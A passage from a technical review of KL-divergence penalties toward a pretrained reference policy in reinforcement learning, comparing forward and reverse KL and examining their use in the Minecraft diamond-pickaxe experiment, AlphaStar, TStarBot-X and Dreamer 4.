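for every action. The second term is a bonus that grows as the policy takes an action less often than the reference policy would. At the optimum, each action's value plus its bonus comes to the same total, as *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) points out. That paper finds λ with Newton's method. Fine-tuning never calculates λ, because gradient steps move the policy towards the balance on their own.

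Take two actions that the reference policy chooses equally often, with values of 1 and 0 and a coefficient of 0.2. Under the forward KL, λ has to satisfy

0.1/(λ − 1) + 0.1/λ = 1

which gives λ ≈ 1.11. The worse action keeps a probability of 0.1/1.11, or about 9%. Under the reverse KL, the worse action is exp(−1/0.2) = exp(−5) times as likely as the better one, which leaves it about 0.7%.

As the gap in value between two actions grows, the worse action's probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/gap under the forward KL and exponentially under the reverse KL.

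| With a coefficient of 0.2 | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Probability left for the worse of two equally likely actions, gap of 1 | 9% | 0.7% |
| The same, gap of 2 | 4.8% | 0.005% |
| The same, gap of 10 | 1% | about 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |
| Gap needed to raise a 1% action to 50% | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Gap needed to raise a one-in-a-million action to 50% | 0.40 | 2.76 |

In the last two rows, by contrast, the reverse KL is the stricter penalty. Raising a 1% action to 50% requires a gap of 0.2 × ln 99 ≈ 0.92 under the reverse KL, and the required gap keeps growing for rarer actions. Under the forward KL it never exceeds 0.4, however rare the action was, because the forward KL weights each disagreement by the reference policy's probability. If the fine-tuned policy gives half the total probability to an action that the reference policy never takes, and the other actions keep their relative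 proportions, the forward KL is at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, while the reverse KL has no upper limit.

The forward KL therefore suits an agent that has to keep trying things people do, even when they do not yet earn reward, while the reverse KL suits one that must avoid things people would not do, such as exploiting a fault in the reward. The forward KL also pushes harder to restore an action that the tuned policy has almost stopped taking. If the reference policy takes an action half the time and the tuned policy takes it 1% of the time, the forward KL pushes the action's score up with a strength of 0.49 times the coefficient. The reverse KL pushes with a strength of about 0.045 times the coefficient, because its push contains π_θ(a) as a factor and so fades as the action becomes rare.

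Even the forward KL gives limited protection to a skill that takes many steps. Suppose a skill needs ten particular actions in a row, and the play policy chooses each one half the time. The play policy then completes the sequence about once in a thousand attempts. If some rewarded alternative is worth 1 more at every step, the forward KL leaves each action at 9%, and the chance of completing all ten falls to about one in thirty billion. The penalty therefore preserves long skills mainly where the reward does not strongly favour other actions. It also does not help the agent discover that a rare action is valuable. The table assumes known values, but the agent learns them by trying actions, and it will seldom try one with a probability of one in a million.

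The direction of the KL divergence hardly matters while the two policies are close. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) uses a Taylor expansion to compare the two penalties for nearly equal policies. If the reference policy splits two actions 50 to 50 and the tuned policy splits them 55 to 45, both divergences are about 0.0050 nats. That paper penalised divergence from the policy's own last version, which is never far away. The tuned policy can move very far from a frozen play policy, so the choice of direction matters more in that case.

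Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, compared the forward and reverse KL by training a three-billion-parameter language model to answer questions using a search engine. The model averaged 42.3% across seven question sets with the forward KL and 36.4% with the reverse KL. The forward KL also kept the model's choices more varied for most of training. The reverse KL caught up when they added a term that moved some probability away from the most likely choices, which suggests that it had scored lower because the policy narrowed too early. This is only indirect evidence for game agents, because the task was text-based and the reference policy was a moving average of the tuned policy's weights instead of a frozen copy.

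### Equal values and the entropy bonus

If all the actions in a situation have the same value, the optimum under either penalty is π = π_ref, so the agent goes back to acting like the people it learned from. In the reverse formula, the exponential factor is the same for every action and cancels out. In the forward formula, λ − Q(a) equals ρ for every action and cancels the ρ in the numerator. With an entropy bonus in place of the penalty, the optimum gives every action equal probability.

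In a game with sparse rewards, an agent often assigns equal value to different actions. Until it has learned that an iron ingot is valuable, for example, it has no reason to prefer operating a furnace to jumping on the spot. In such cases, Baker and colleagues expected the pretrained policy to be much more likely than random key presses to lead to something new.

In Minecraft, the agent can open its inventory with only one of its thousands of button combinations, because that key excludes all the others. An agent that chose evenly among the combinations would open it about once every seven minutes, and each game lasts ten minutes. Added randomness also makes it harder to repeat one action many times in a row. A policy that attacks with probability 0.99 at each step has a 55% chance of making the 60 consecutive attacks needed to get a log. If an entropy bonus lowers that probability to 0.9,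 the chance falls to about 0.2%.

An entropy bonus is in effect a reverse KL penalty toward random play. Baker and colleagues replaced random play with the pretrained policy and used the forward KL, so their penalty contains no entropy bonus. Up to a constant, it is a behavioural cloning loss in which the label for each frame is the pretrained policy's full set of action probabilities instead of a single recorded action.

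### Penalty in the loss and penalty in the reward

Many systems put the penalty in the reward instead of the loss. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the usual form, which replaces the reward r at each step with

r′ = r − β · ln [π_θ(a)/π_ref(a)]

for the action a that the agent took. On average, the amount subtracted is β times the reverse KL at that step. The algorithm then maximises the total of r′, and this changes which actions it holds responsible for a divergence. With the penalty in the loss, the system adjusts the probabilities at each step according to the divergence at that step alone. With the penalty in the reward, an action's return includes every later penalty, so the agent also learns to avoid actions that lead to situations where it will diverge.

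Suppose an agent is standing at the mouth of a cave. Few of the recordings show caves, so to play well inside, the agent has to diverge from the play policy by 0.1 nats per frame for 200 frames (ten seconds). With β = 0.2 and no discounting, a penalty in the reward lowers the return from entering the cave by 0.2 × 0.1 × 200 = 4. A penalty in the loss doesn't lower this return, but it still pulls the agent towards the play policy in every frame inside. Putting the penalty in the reward therefore keeps the agent in places where it can play well while staying close to the play policy. This is useful when the task reward is unreliable, but it can keep the agent away from the parts of the game it most needs to learn. The total penalty also grows with the length of the episode.

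The formula π_ref(a) · exp(Q(a)/β)/Z applies to both versions, but Q differs between them. With the penalty in the reward, Q is the expected reward minus later penalties, and the formula describes the best policy for the whole task. With the penalty in the loss, Q contains only reward. The update in this version also ignores how the agent's actions affect which states it visits, so it does not exactly minimise the average divergence over an episode.

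Experiments have given mixed results on which version works better. *Residual Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the same two versions for the entropy bonus on simulated robots. In the HalfCheetah running task, performance over five runs averaged 4,994 with the bonus in the reward and 3,292 with it in the loss. In the Ant task, the two were about equal. Individual runs varied widely, the best runs of each version scored about the same, and the two versions gave the bonus different weights.

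Zhang and Ba reached the opposite conclusion for language models. On their search task, a published method with the penalty in the reward scored 10.6%, while ordinary training with the penalty in the loss scored 31.2%. They recommend putting the penalty in the loss when sequences are long and rewards are reliable. A ten-minute Minecraft game has 12,000 actions and a fixed rule for rewarding items, so it is closer to the case they describe. However, none of these experiments tested a game agent trained on human play.

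Wang and colleagues also offer a way to interpret the penalty in the reward. It splits into two parts,

r′ = r + β ln π_ref(a) − β ln π_θ(a)

The KL penalty adds two terms to the reward. The first rewards the agent for doing what the reference policy would probably do, and the second is an entropy bonus. If the reference policy is optimal for some unknown reward plus an entropy bonus of the same weight, training with the KL penalty gives the optimal policy for the unknown reward and the new reward combined, with the same entropy bonus. For a policy trained on human play, its action probabilities would then serve as a substitute for a reward based on what the players were trying to achieve.

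The assumption is strong for human players, who make mistakes, and it did not hold well even for simulated robots trained on reward. Wang and colleagues took an Ant policy that scored 4,581 on its original task and fine-tuned it on an added reward for moving sideways, with a KL penalty. Its score on the original task fell to 369. The combined score also fell, from 4,875 to 4,019, so the added reward did not make up for the loss. When they gave the two parts of the penalty separate weights, the combined score rose to 5,568. But in another task, Hopper, neither version matched the policy they had started from.

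### Minecraft's action space

To compute a KL divergence exactly, the system needs both policies' probabilities for every possible action. Baker and colleagues kept the number of button combinations in Minecraft manageable by excluding those that make no sense, such as moving forwards and backwards at once. This leaves three pairs of opposing keys with three options each, ten options for choosing an item, and four keys that can each be on or off. One further setting determines whether the mouse moves, and opening the inventory counts as an action of its own:

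3³ × 10 × 2⁴ × 2 + 1 = 8,641

(The paper gives the total as 8,461, apparently with two digits swapped.) The 121 mouse movements have a separate set of probabilities, because a single list pairing every combination with every movement would have more than half a million entries.

The KL divergence follows the same structure:

KL = KL_buttons + m · KL_mouse

Here m is the probability of moving the mouse under whichever policy comes first in the divergence, which for the forward KL is the reference policy. If the divergence is 0.05 nats for the buttons and 0.3 nats for the mouse movements, and the reference policy moves the mouse 40% of the time, the total is 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.17 nats. Without the factor m, the penalty would give full weight to disagreements about mouse movements even when the reference policy would almost always keep the mouse still. The exact divergence needs 8,762 terms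 per frame, and both networks already produce all the probabilities.

Adding up a separate divergence for each key is simpler, but it can miss large changes in behaviour. Baker and colleagues give an example in which half the players move forward and attack, while the other half move left and drop an item. A policy that decides on each key independently can match how often people press each of these four keys, but it will then choose each of the 16 possible combinations equally often. Its summed per-key divergence from the players is zero, but over whole combinations the forward KL is ln 8 ≈ 2.08 nats, and the reverse KL is infinite because the policy uses combinations that no player used. Similarly, in their experiments, a version of the cloned policy with independent keys often pressed nothing, even though the team had removed every idle frame from its training data.

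### Estimating the divergence from samples

Some action spaces are too large for an exact calculation. Language models choose each token from a vocabulary of typically 130,000 to 260,000 entries, and storing both policies' probabilities for every position in a long text takes a lot of memory. An agent whose action is a chain of choices, each depending on the one before, has too many possible chains to list. In such cases, the system has to estimate the divergence using the actions the agent took.

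The simplest estimate of the reverse KL is ln [π_θ(a)/π_ref(a)] for an action a sampled from the tuned policy. Suppose the tuned policy attacks 90% of the time, the reference policy attacks 50% of the time, and both otherwise wait. The estimate is then 0.59 when the agent attacks and −1.61 when it waits. Weighted by how often the tuned policy takes each action, the estimates average 0.37 nats, which is the true KL. A single estimate can be negative even though the true KL never is.

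This estimate is correct on average, but its gradient can still be wrong. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that the estimate works when the system subtracts it from the reward, but that its gradient averages zero when the system differentiates it directly as part of the loss. In the example, each attack moves the score for attacking by 0.1 in one direction, and each wait moves it by 0.9 in the other. Attacks are nine times as common, so the movements cancel on average. A developer who made this mistake would see a plausible KL value on the training graphs, but the penalty would add only noise to the gradient.

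GRPO, a widely used algorithm for training language models, has a different mismatch, between the value of its KL estimate and the estimate's gradient. The estimate is w − 1 − ln w, where w = π_ref(a)/π_θ(a). It is never negative, and its average is the reverse KL. But *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that when the samples come from the current policy, training on this estimate follows the gradient of the forward KL. Zhang and Ba correct this by multiplying the estimate by a ratio that always equals 1 but has a nonzero gradient.

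They also propose a compromise between exact and sampled KL, which computes the exact terms for the k most probable actions and estimates the rest from one additional sample. With k = 32 and the forward KL, the average score on their search task was 42.3%, compared with 34.8% for GRPO's estimate. They attribute the gain to the policy learning from the reference policy's probabilities for many actions at each step, instead of only the one it sampled. Minecraft's action space is small enough to compute the KL exactly, which lets the policy learn from the reference probabilities of every action.

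## The Minecraft diamond-pickaxe experiment

The main evidence for the penalty in Minecraft comes from agents that Baker and colleagues trained in 2022 to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, starting in a new world with nothing. A proficient player usually takes more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions. The best agent trained with the penalty made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of its games, while an agent trained from the same starting policy without the penalty never got further than a crafting table.

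### From web video to a play policy

Baker and colleagues searched the web for Minecraft videos and found about 270,000 hours. Much of this was unsuitable because some videos had a channel logo or the player's face over the picture, and others showed game modes in which players don't have to gather their own materials. The team trained a classifier on 8,800 hand-labelled frames to pick out the usable segments, which came to about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model that labelled these segments predicted 90.6% of key presses correctly and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement on recordings held out from its training.

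The team used the labelled video to clone a play policy with half a billion weights, which they call the foundation model. It made an average of 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, while the paid contractors made 5.44. In tests with smaller datasets, cloned policies made crafting tables only when trained on more than 5,000 hours of recordings.

Next, the team trained the policy further by behavioural cloning on about 3,000 hours of video from the start of players' games. They kept only the first five minutes of videos whose accompanying text contained phrases such as "new world" or "episode 1". The early-game model made 2.5 times as many crafting tables as the foundation model and 6.1 times as many planks. It still made only about one crafting table every two hours, and the team saw no new behaviours.

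The team also tried a different dataset for this step, 420 hours of contractors building basic houses. It had a much larger effect. The policy made 213 times as many crafting tables as the foundation model and began to make wooden and stone tools. In a preliminary comparison of the two models under reinforcement learning, the house-building model earned more reward at first. But the early-game model overtook it after 800,000 games and showed signs of smelting iron, so the team chose the early-game model for the main experiment.

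Reinforcement learning used a smaller version of the network, with 248 million weights, to save computing power. Training covered about 1.4 million ten-minute games, or nearly 27 years of play. It took six days on 80 GPUs and 56,719 CPUs, with most of the CPUs running the game.

### The item rewards

The agent earned points for each item it obtained on the way to a diamond pickaxe. For most items, it stopped earning points after collecting roughly as many as a person might gather.

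| Item | Quantity rewarded | Points for that quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | 8 | 1 |
| Planks | 20 | 1 |
| Sticks | 16 | 1 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 11 | 1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 1 | 1 |
| Furnace | 1 | 1 |
| Coal | 5 | 2 |
| Torches | 16 | 2 |
| Iron ore | 3 | 4 |
| Iron ingots | 3 | 4 |
| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 4 |
| Diamonds | no limit | 8 for every three |
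| Diamond pickaxes | no limit | 8 each |

Everything up to and including the furnace is worth 8 points in total, and everything up to and including the iron pickaxe is worth 24. Each plank earns a twentieth of a point. If each had earned a full point, the agent might have kept making planks instead of building a crafting table.

Despite the long list, rewards are sparse. After making an iron pickaxe, people often need more than 10,000 further actions to find a diamond, and a whole game lasts only 12,000. The training algorithm also reduces the value of a reward by 0.1% for every step the agent waits, so a reward 1,000 steps away counts for 37% of its value, and one 10,000 steps away for less than 0.005%. The agent also drops everything it is carrying when it dies, so it can lose its progress.

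The rewards are also sometimes deceptive, because the quickest way to earn one can make the next harder to reach. Once the agent has a wooden pickaxe, it can get cobblestone fastest by digging straight down and leaving its crafting table behind. But it needs a crafting table to turn the cobblestone into a stone pickaxe, so it would do better to spend a few seconds picking up the table first, even though this delays the cobblestone reward.

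### The four training runs

The team compared four ways of training the agent.

| Starting policy | KL penalty | Entropy bonus | Learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | no | yes | 2×10⁻⁵ | almost no reward |
| Foundation model | yes | no | 2×10⁻⁵ | reward near 13; stops before smelting iron |
| Early-game model | yes | no | 2×10⁻⁵ | reward of 25; makes some diamond pickaxes |
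| Early-game model | no | none listed | 3×10⁻⁶ | only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

The agent that started from random weights never learned to collect logs reliably. It occasionally picked up sticks by breaking leaves, which is easy but inefficient.

Starting from the foundation model, the agent learned every step up to making furnaces and mining iron ore. It did not learn to smelt the ore into the ingots needed for an iron pickaxe. Its reward of about 13 fits this, since the wooden and stone items and the iron ore are together worth 12.

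The agent that started from the early-game model did learn to smelt. It made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Contractors with the same goal did so in 57%, 15% and 12% of games. (These percentages apparently count only the first ten minutes of the contractors' 20-minute games.) The agent fell behind people only at the last step. When people found a diamond, they went on to make the pickaxe about four times out of five, while the agent did so about one time in eight. The pickaxe takes three diamonds, so the agent may often have found too few.

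Earlier Minecraft agents using simplified controls had found diamonds in about 0.1% of 15-minute games. Baker and colleagues knew of no earlier agent that had made a diamond pickaxe. Theirs did, and it also learned useful habits, such as returning to crafting tables it had placed and burning old wooden pickaxes as furnace fuel.

Without the penalty, the early-game model stopped improving after about 100,000 games, or 7% of the usual training. It had learned to reliably obtain logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, the four items it could already obtain before reinforcement learning began. Together they are worth at most 4 points.

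### Iron smelting as a latent skill

Baker and colleagues use iron smelting to explain what they wanted the penalty to protect. To smelt iron, a player opens a furnace, drags ore and fuel into the right slots, and waits for the ingot. Before that, the player has to make a wooden pickaxe, mine cobblestone, make a stone pickaxe and a furnace, and find iron ore. The foundation model never completes this whole sequence unprompted, but its training videos included people smelting, so it may be able to smelt iron if it has a furnace, ore and fuel. This latent skill would earn no reward while the agent was still learning to chop trees.

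The KL penalty is of little use for an action that the play policy hardly ever takes. The agent fine-tuned from the foundation model with this penalty eventually obtained furnaces and iron ore, but it still failed to smelt. Baker and colleagues suggest that the foundation model was too unlikely to smelt iron, even with the right materials.

The early-game model's success is harder to explain. Its extra training came from the first five minutes of players' games, when few players would have reached iron. The agent may have mastered the early steps sooner, which gave it more games, and more time in each game, to try the furnace. Chance may also have played a part, because the result depends on a single discovery and the team ran each version only once. But the early-game model also showed signs of smelting under quite different conditions in the preliminary comparison, where the penalty was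 twice as strong, the learning rate was three times as high and later items earned no extra points.

A simple test would have been to give each cloned policy a furnace, ore and fuel, and count how often it made an ingot before any reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues report no such test, so the claim that smelting was a latent skill rests on the contents of the training videos and on what happened later.

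### Was forgetting the cause?

Baker and colleagues conclude that the agent without the penalty probably forgot how to make a wooden pickaxe while learning to collect logs and make planks. The result fits this explanation, and Scheller and colleagues had already seen reinforcement learning improve the early steps of a Minecraft task and worsen the later ones. But removing the penalty from the early-game run changed several things at once, and some of those changes could have hurt the agent's performance for reasons other than forgetting.

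One is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. The agent without the KL penalty trained at 3×10⁻⁶, about a seventh of the rate in the other runs. Slower learning is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the agent's reward levelled off early and stayed there, whereas an agent that was only learning slowly would have kept improving. The team also tried five learning rates for this run and reported the best.

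The results at the standard rate of 2×10⁻⁵ are harder to explain by forgetting. The unprotected agent did far worse at this rate and did not even learn to collect logs, which the early-game model could already do. Collecting logs is the first step in the game and earns points immediately. Since the agent uses this skill and gets rewarded for it in nearly every game, its loss can't be due to a long wait before the skill becomes useful, and something must have been going wrong in situations the agent visited all the time.

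Baker and colleagues suspect that the updates were too large, especially early on, while the value function was still untrained, and that the penalty prevents this. If they are right, the penalty both steadies the early updates and protects latent skills, and we can't tell from the experiment how much each effect contributed to the improvement. Training only the value function for a while before changing the policy, as Wołczyk and colleagues later did in NetHack, would have helped to separate the two effects. The lower learning rate reduced the problem of large updates but may not have removed it.

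Exploration is another possible factor. The KL term replaced the usual entropy bonus, and the paper lists an entropy bonus only for the agent that started from random weights. So the early-game model trained without the KL penalty apparently had nothing in its training objective to keep its choices varied.

This could matter a lot for the wooden pickaxe. To make one, the agent has to place its crafting table, open it, and arrange planks and sticks inside. The agent without the penalty had learned to obtain the table, planks and sticks, so it must often have had the chance to try. If training on the four familiar items made its behaviour more repetitive, it could have stopped trying anything else with the table, whether or not learning in other situations had interfered with the skill. The penalty would still have pushed an agent toward what players usually do next.

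The experiment shows only that the KL penalty is better than having no such term. It doesn't show how the penalty compares with an entropy bonus, the usual alternative. A fifth run, with the early-game model and an entropy bonus but no KL penalty, would have tested this.

Poor exploration may also partly be a form of forgetting. In Montezuma's Revenge, Wołczyk and colleagues found that agents with and without replay cloning both left the first room quickly, although neither had seen it in pretraining. Later in training, the agent without replay cloning visited fewer different rooms. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that an agent can forget how to explore, just as it can forget how to perform a task. Something similar could have happened in Minecraft, where the agent relies largely on habits learned from players to find new items.

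Testing the skill itself would give the most direct evidence of forgetting. The team could have taken copies of the unprotected agent saved at different points in training, given each one a crafting table, planks and sticks, and measured how often it made a pickaxe. A steady decline from the early-game model's rate would have shown that the agent was losing the skill, and comparing runs with and without an entropy bonus would have helped to show why. Wołczyk and colleagues ran this kind of test from saved NetHack games, and their results are better evidence than the Minecraft experiment that forgetting occurs during fine-tuning. The Minecraft experiment is more useful for showing that the penalty can make a large practical difference to an agent trained on human play.

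That practical difference is probably real even though each result comes from one run. Baker and colleagues could not afford to repeat the runs, and they argue that deep learning results tend to vary little between runs. That argument is weak for reinforcement learning, where a lucky discovery can change the course of a run. Still, the gap between at most 4 points and 25 is very large, and the agent without the penalty did poorly at all five learning rates. The gap between the foundation model and the early-game model is less certain, because so much of it depended on whether the agent discovered smelting.

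### Replications and later tests

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the diamond-pickaxe experiment. OpenAI released the model weights, model code, Minecraft environment and contractors' recordings, but not the reinforcement learning code, which Cai, Mu and colleagues (2024) describe in *MineStudio* as difficult to replicate. Computing power is another obstacle, since each run of the original design would need tens of thousands of CPUs.

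MineStudio, an open-source package for building Minecraft agents, includes a new implementation of PPO with the KL penalty. Cai and colleagues report no diamond-pickaxe results with it. The worked example in MineStudio's *Online Training* starts from OpenAI's early-game model and copies the original learning rate and penalty settings, but the task is to kill cows. The agent begins with an iron sword and ten cows nearby, and earns a point for each kill. This is a reasonable way to check that the software runs, but it provides little evidence about latent skills, because the agent can start earning rewards at once without completing a long sequence of steps.

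The code also differs from the original method in ways that would matter for a replication. Baker and colleagues give a formula for the forward KL, while MineStudio computes the reverse KL. The developers seem unsure which is right, since they raise the question in a comment beside the calculation. Because the reverse KL is weaker at restoring abandoned actions, a failure with this code would not necessarily count against the original penalty. MineStudio also uses ordinary PPO instead of phasic policy gradient.

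Two other features of MineStudio would help test the explanations above. It has a separate setting for the entropy bonus, so a researcher could compare the bonus directly with the KL penalty. It also has an optional warm-up period that trains the value function while a KL term holds the policy in place. The cow example uses neither feature. A second example configuration switches off both the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, but it comes without results.

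Other researchers have adopted the penalty for their own Minecraft agents. *Auto MC-Reward* (2023) uses it to preserve abilities such as digging horizontal tunnels and to prevent overly large policy updates. The system also uses an entropy bonus and trains the value function for two iterations before fine-tuning the policy. It therefore combines all three protections, whose individual effects could not be separated in the original experiment, but trains on only 256,000 frames, compared with 16.8 billion in that experiment.

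In *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*, Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023) divided the task into subgoals, such as collecting a particular item, and fine-tuned OpenAI's play policy by training a separate set of small add-on layers for each one. Each set contained 9.5 million weights, about 2% of the size of the full network. Because the sets were separate and the original weights stayed frozen, learning one subgoal could not overwrite what the agent had learned for another. They still used a KL penalty that faded over time, and report that their experiments confirmed its importance. This suggests that the penalty is useful even when most of the network can't change, perhaps because it keeps exploration close to human play or steadies the updates.

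*Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents* contains the closest later test, comparing training with and without a KL penalty toward the pretrained policy. It uses 100,000 generated Minecraft tasks in which the agent must find and interact with an object shown from a different viewpoint. Without the penalty, performance fluctuated and then collapsed late in training. The value function had been trained extensively by then, so an untrained value function is not a convincing explanation for the collapse. The penalty seems to keep training stable well beyond the first few updates. But the collapse looks different from the early stall in the diamond-pickaxe experiment, because these tasks do not form a long chain in which each item unlocks the next, and the agent got worse at the tasks it was training on.

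## The penalty in StarCraft II and in offline Minecraft training

In the diamond-pickaxe experiment, the penalty was meant to protect skills the agent would need later in the same game. Other teams have used the same penalty for different purposes. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, trained against copies of itself, and the penalty was meant to keep it practising a wide range of human strategies. Dreamer 4, a Minecraft agent from 2025, trained entirely inside a learned simulator, and the penalty was meant to keep it close to human play because the simulator may predict other situations badly.

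### How AlphaStar used human play

StarCraft II has three races, each with its own units and buildings, and Vinyals and colleagues cloned a separate policy for each. At this stage they mainly wanted variety. The cloned policies could build every unit in the game, and their play varied noticeably between games.

The team summarised the strategy in each replay with a statistic, z. It contained the build order (the first 20 buildings and units the player made) and a record of which units, buildings, effects and upgrades appeared during the game. The policy received z along with its observations, so it learned to play the strategy that z described. In 10% of cases the team set z to zero, which taught the policy to play without being given a strategy.

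During reinforcement learning, the team used extra rewards alongside the KL penalty toward the cloned policy. The main agents earned these rewards for following a z drawn at random from the human replays. One reward depended on the number of changes needed to turn the agent's build order into the one in z (the edit distance). Another depended on the number of differences between the agent's record of units and upgrades and the record in z. Each type of reward applied with a probability of 25%.

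The KL penalty compares the policies one step at a time, so an agent can drop a whole strategy with little penalty. Suppose that at one point in the opening, 10% of players start building aircraft and the rest continue with ground units. An agent that never builds aircraft has a reverse KL of ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11 nats at that step. If it then plays like a typical ground-unit player, it incurs almost no further penalty for the rest of the game. Rewarding the agent for following a z that includes aircraft counters this by giving it a reason to keep building them.

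The article does not state the direction or weight of AlphaStar's KL term. It lists an entropy bonus alongside that term, whereas Baker and colleagues replaced the entropy bonus with the KL penalty.

### Self-play and the human-data ablation

An agent that trains against itself partly determines which situations it will face. If none of its opponents builds aircraft, it gets no practice at shooting aircraft down, and updates from other situations can erode that skill. Self-play can also cycle among strategies when one beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first.

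AlphaStar's main agents therefore played in a league with frozen copies of earlier agents and with exploiters, which were agents that looked for weaknesses in the others. Main exploiters were reset to the cloned weights each time they added a copy of themselves to the league, and league exploiters were reset a quarter of the times they added one. The main agents were never reset in 44 days of training, so only the KL penalty and z continued to tie them to human play.

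Vinyals and colleagues tested the use of human data in a simpler setting, with one map, one race and no exploiters. They measured strength in Elo, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. A bot that never acts scores 0, and the game's built-in "Elite" bot scores 603.

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Cloned policy without reinforcement learning | 936 |
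| Reinforcement learning from the cloned policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the KL penalty and z | 1,540 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning improved the cloned policy by only 84 points. Adding the penalty gained another 380. By the team's rating formula, a lead of 84 points means winning about 55% of games, and a lead of 380 means winning about 72%. (An approximation printed beside the formula gives 58% and 83%.)

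These runs probably also compare an entropy bonus alone with an entropy bonus plus a KL penalty, which the diamond-pickaxe experiment did not do. AlphaStar's usual loss includes an entropy bonus, and the team presumably kept it in every run because this test was about human data. If so, the bonus was much less effective alone than with the KL penalty.

The ratings measure the variety of an agent's play only indirectly. Some of the test opponents had learned to follow particular human strategies, such as attacking with early flying units, so an agent that could no longer handle these would lose points. But the penalty could also have raised the rating by steadying the updates, as Baker and colleagues suspected in Minecraft. The team did not test z without the KL penalty, so the 140 points that z added may depend on the penalty. Each rating comes from 11,000 games, so it measures the trained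 agent precisely, but it does not show how much the rating would change if the training were repeated.

Another test suggests that the penalty did not prevent all forgetting. The team recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaged this over training. Agents that played only against current agents averaged 46%, while those that also played against past versions averaged 71%, although their Elo ratings were almost the same (1,519 and 1,540). Both presumably trained with the KL penalty and z, since the 1,540 rating matches that of the full method in the table. The penalty keeps the agent close to a policy cloned from human play, so it does not directly protect tactics the agent discovered for itself. Games against past versions make the agent keep using those tactics.

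Staying close to human play also seems to have discouraged AlphaStar from exploiting its interface. The agent could select units anywhere on the map and target locations outside the camera view more precisely than people can. Vinyals and colleagues report that it did not appear to take advantage of these abilities, and they attribute this to its grounding in human data.

### Loss of diversity in TStarBot-X

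AlphaStar's results came from a very large training run. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) re-implemented the method at Tencent with much less computing power, for one map and one race, the Zerg. AlphaStar's league processed training data about 50 times as fast as Tencent's system did. The Tencent agent was also penalized for diverging from its cloned policy, but only during the first four minutes of each match.

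In a small version of AlphaStar's league, the agents kept getting stronger, but their strategies became much less varied within five days. They mainly built Zerglings, Roaches, Banelings, Queens and Ravagers, and gradually stopped building other units. In the team's experiments, z also lost much of its influence on the main agent, whose build orders moved away from human ones despite the penalty and the rewards for following z.

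The four-minute limit may have contributed. A Zerg player can produce all five surviving unit types from the Hatchery, the race's basic building. Most of the units that disappeared require one or two upgrades to that building, so they tend to appear later in a match, when the penalty may no longer apply. Han and colleagues do not suggest this explanation. They blame insufficient exploration and the nature of Zerg-against-Zerg games. They have some evidence for the second, because AlphaStar's Zerg agent used only four unit types against human Zerg players in its published games. Some of the narrowing may therefore have been good play.

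The team also tried a stronger incentive to follow human strategies, keeping every reward for following z always on in a two-day experiment. The build orders stopped drifting, but the agent improved much more slowly, so the team went back to turning the rewards on with a probability of 25%.

They had more success with several reference policies. They fine-tuned the cloned policy on six subsets of the replays, each featuring a particular unit or strategy, such as flying Mutalisks or an early attack with workers. Some exploiters started from one of these specialised policies, with a larger coefficient on the penalty for diverging from it. The league then used a much wider range of units. The team had also introduced other kinds of exploiter, so the specialised references may not explain all of the improvement. But the idea is sensible, because a policy cloned from the players who used an unusual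 strategy gives it much more probability than one cloned from all players.

Han and colleagues also wrote rules for a few critical decisions and added a forward KL penalty toward the actions those rules specified, to teach the agent things it had not learned from the replays. For example, when the agent sees enemy aircraft, it should construct a building that unlocks units that can shoot them down. A match may contain one such decision among thousands of steps, so trial and error rarely finds the right response. The team reports that agents trained with AlphaStar's loss without these rules failed to explore many critical strategies. After about a month of training, the main agent won nine of ten games against two players ranked in the Master league, the tier below Grandmaster.

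### Training inside a simulator

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, used a KL penalty when training Dreamer 4, an agent that never played the real game during training. It learned from 2,541 hours of Minecraft recordings made by OpenAI's contractors. The team first trained a world model, a network that predicts the next frames of the game from the player's actions. They then used the same recordings to train a cloned policy for 20 small tasks, such as mining a log, and a reward model that predicts when the agent has completed a task. In the last stage, they trained the policy inside the world model, using the reward model to score the results.

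The last stage trains the policy to reduce

L = −α · mean₊[ln π(a|s)] + (1 − α) · mean₋[ln π(a|s)] + β · KL(π ‖ π_prior)

where mean₊ is an average over the simulated moments with a positive or zero advantage, mean₋ is an average over those with a negative advantage, and π_prior is a frozen copy of the cloned policy. The first term makes successful actions more probable, the second makes unsuccessful ones less probable, and the last is a reverse KL penalty. Hafner and colleagues set α to 0.5 and β to 0.3.

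This loss uses only the sign of the advantage. An action that turns out slightly better than expected counts as much as one that leads to a diamond, so making the rewards larger does not weaken the penalty. β is therefore not directly comparable with a coefficient in a loss that uses the size of the advantage.

To see how strong the penalty is, suppose half of the simulated moments have positive advantages, and in one situation a single action always turns out well while all the others turn out badly. The best trade-off then multiplies the odds of the good action by exp(2/0.3), or about 790. If the cloned policy took that action 1% of the time, the tuned policy could take it 89% of the time, but if the cloned policy took it once in a million times, the tuned policy would still take it less than 0.1% of the time, however large the predicted reward.

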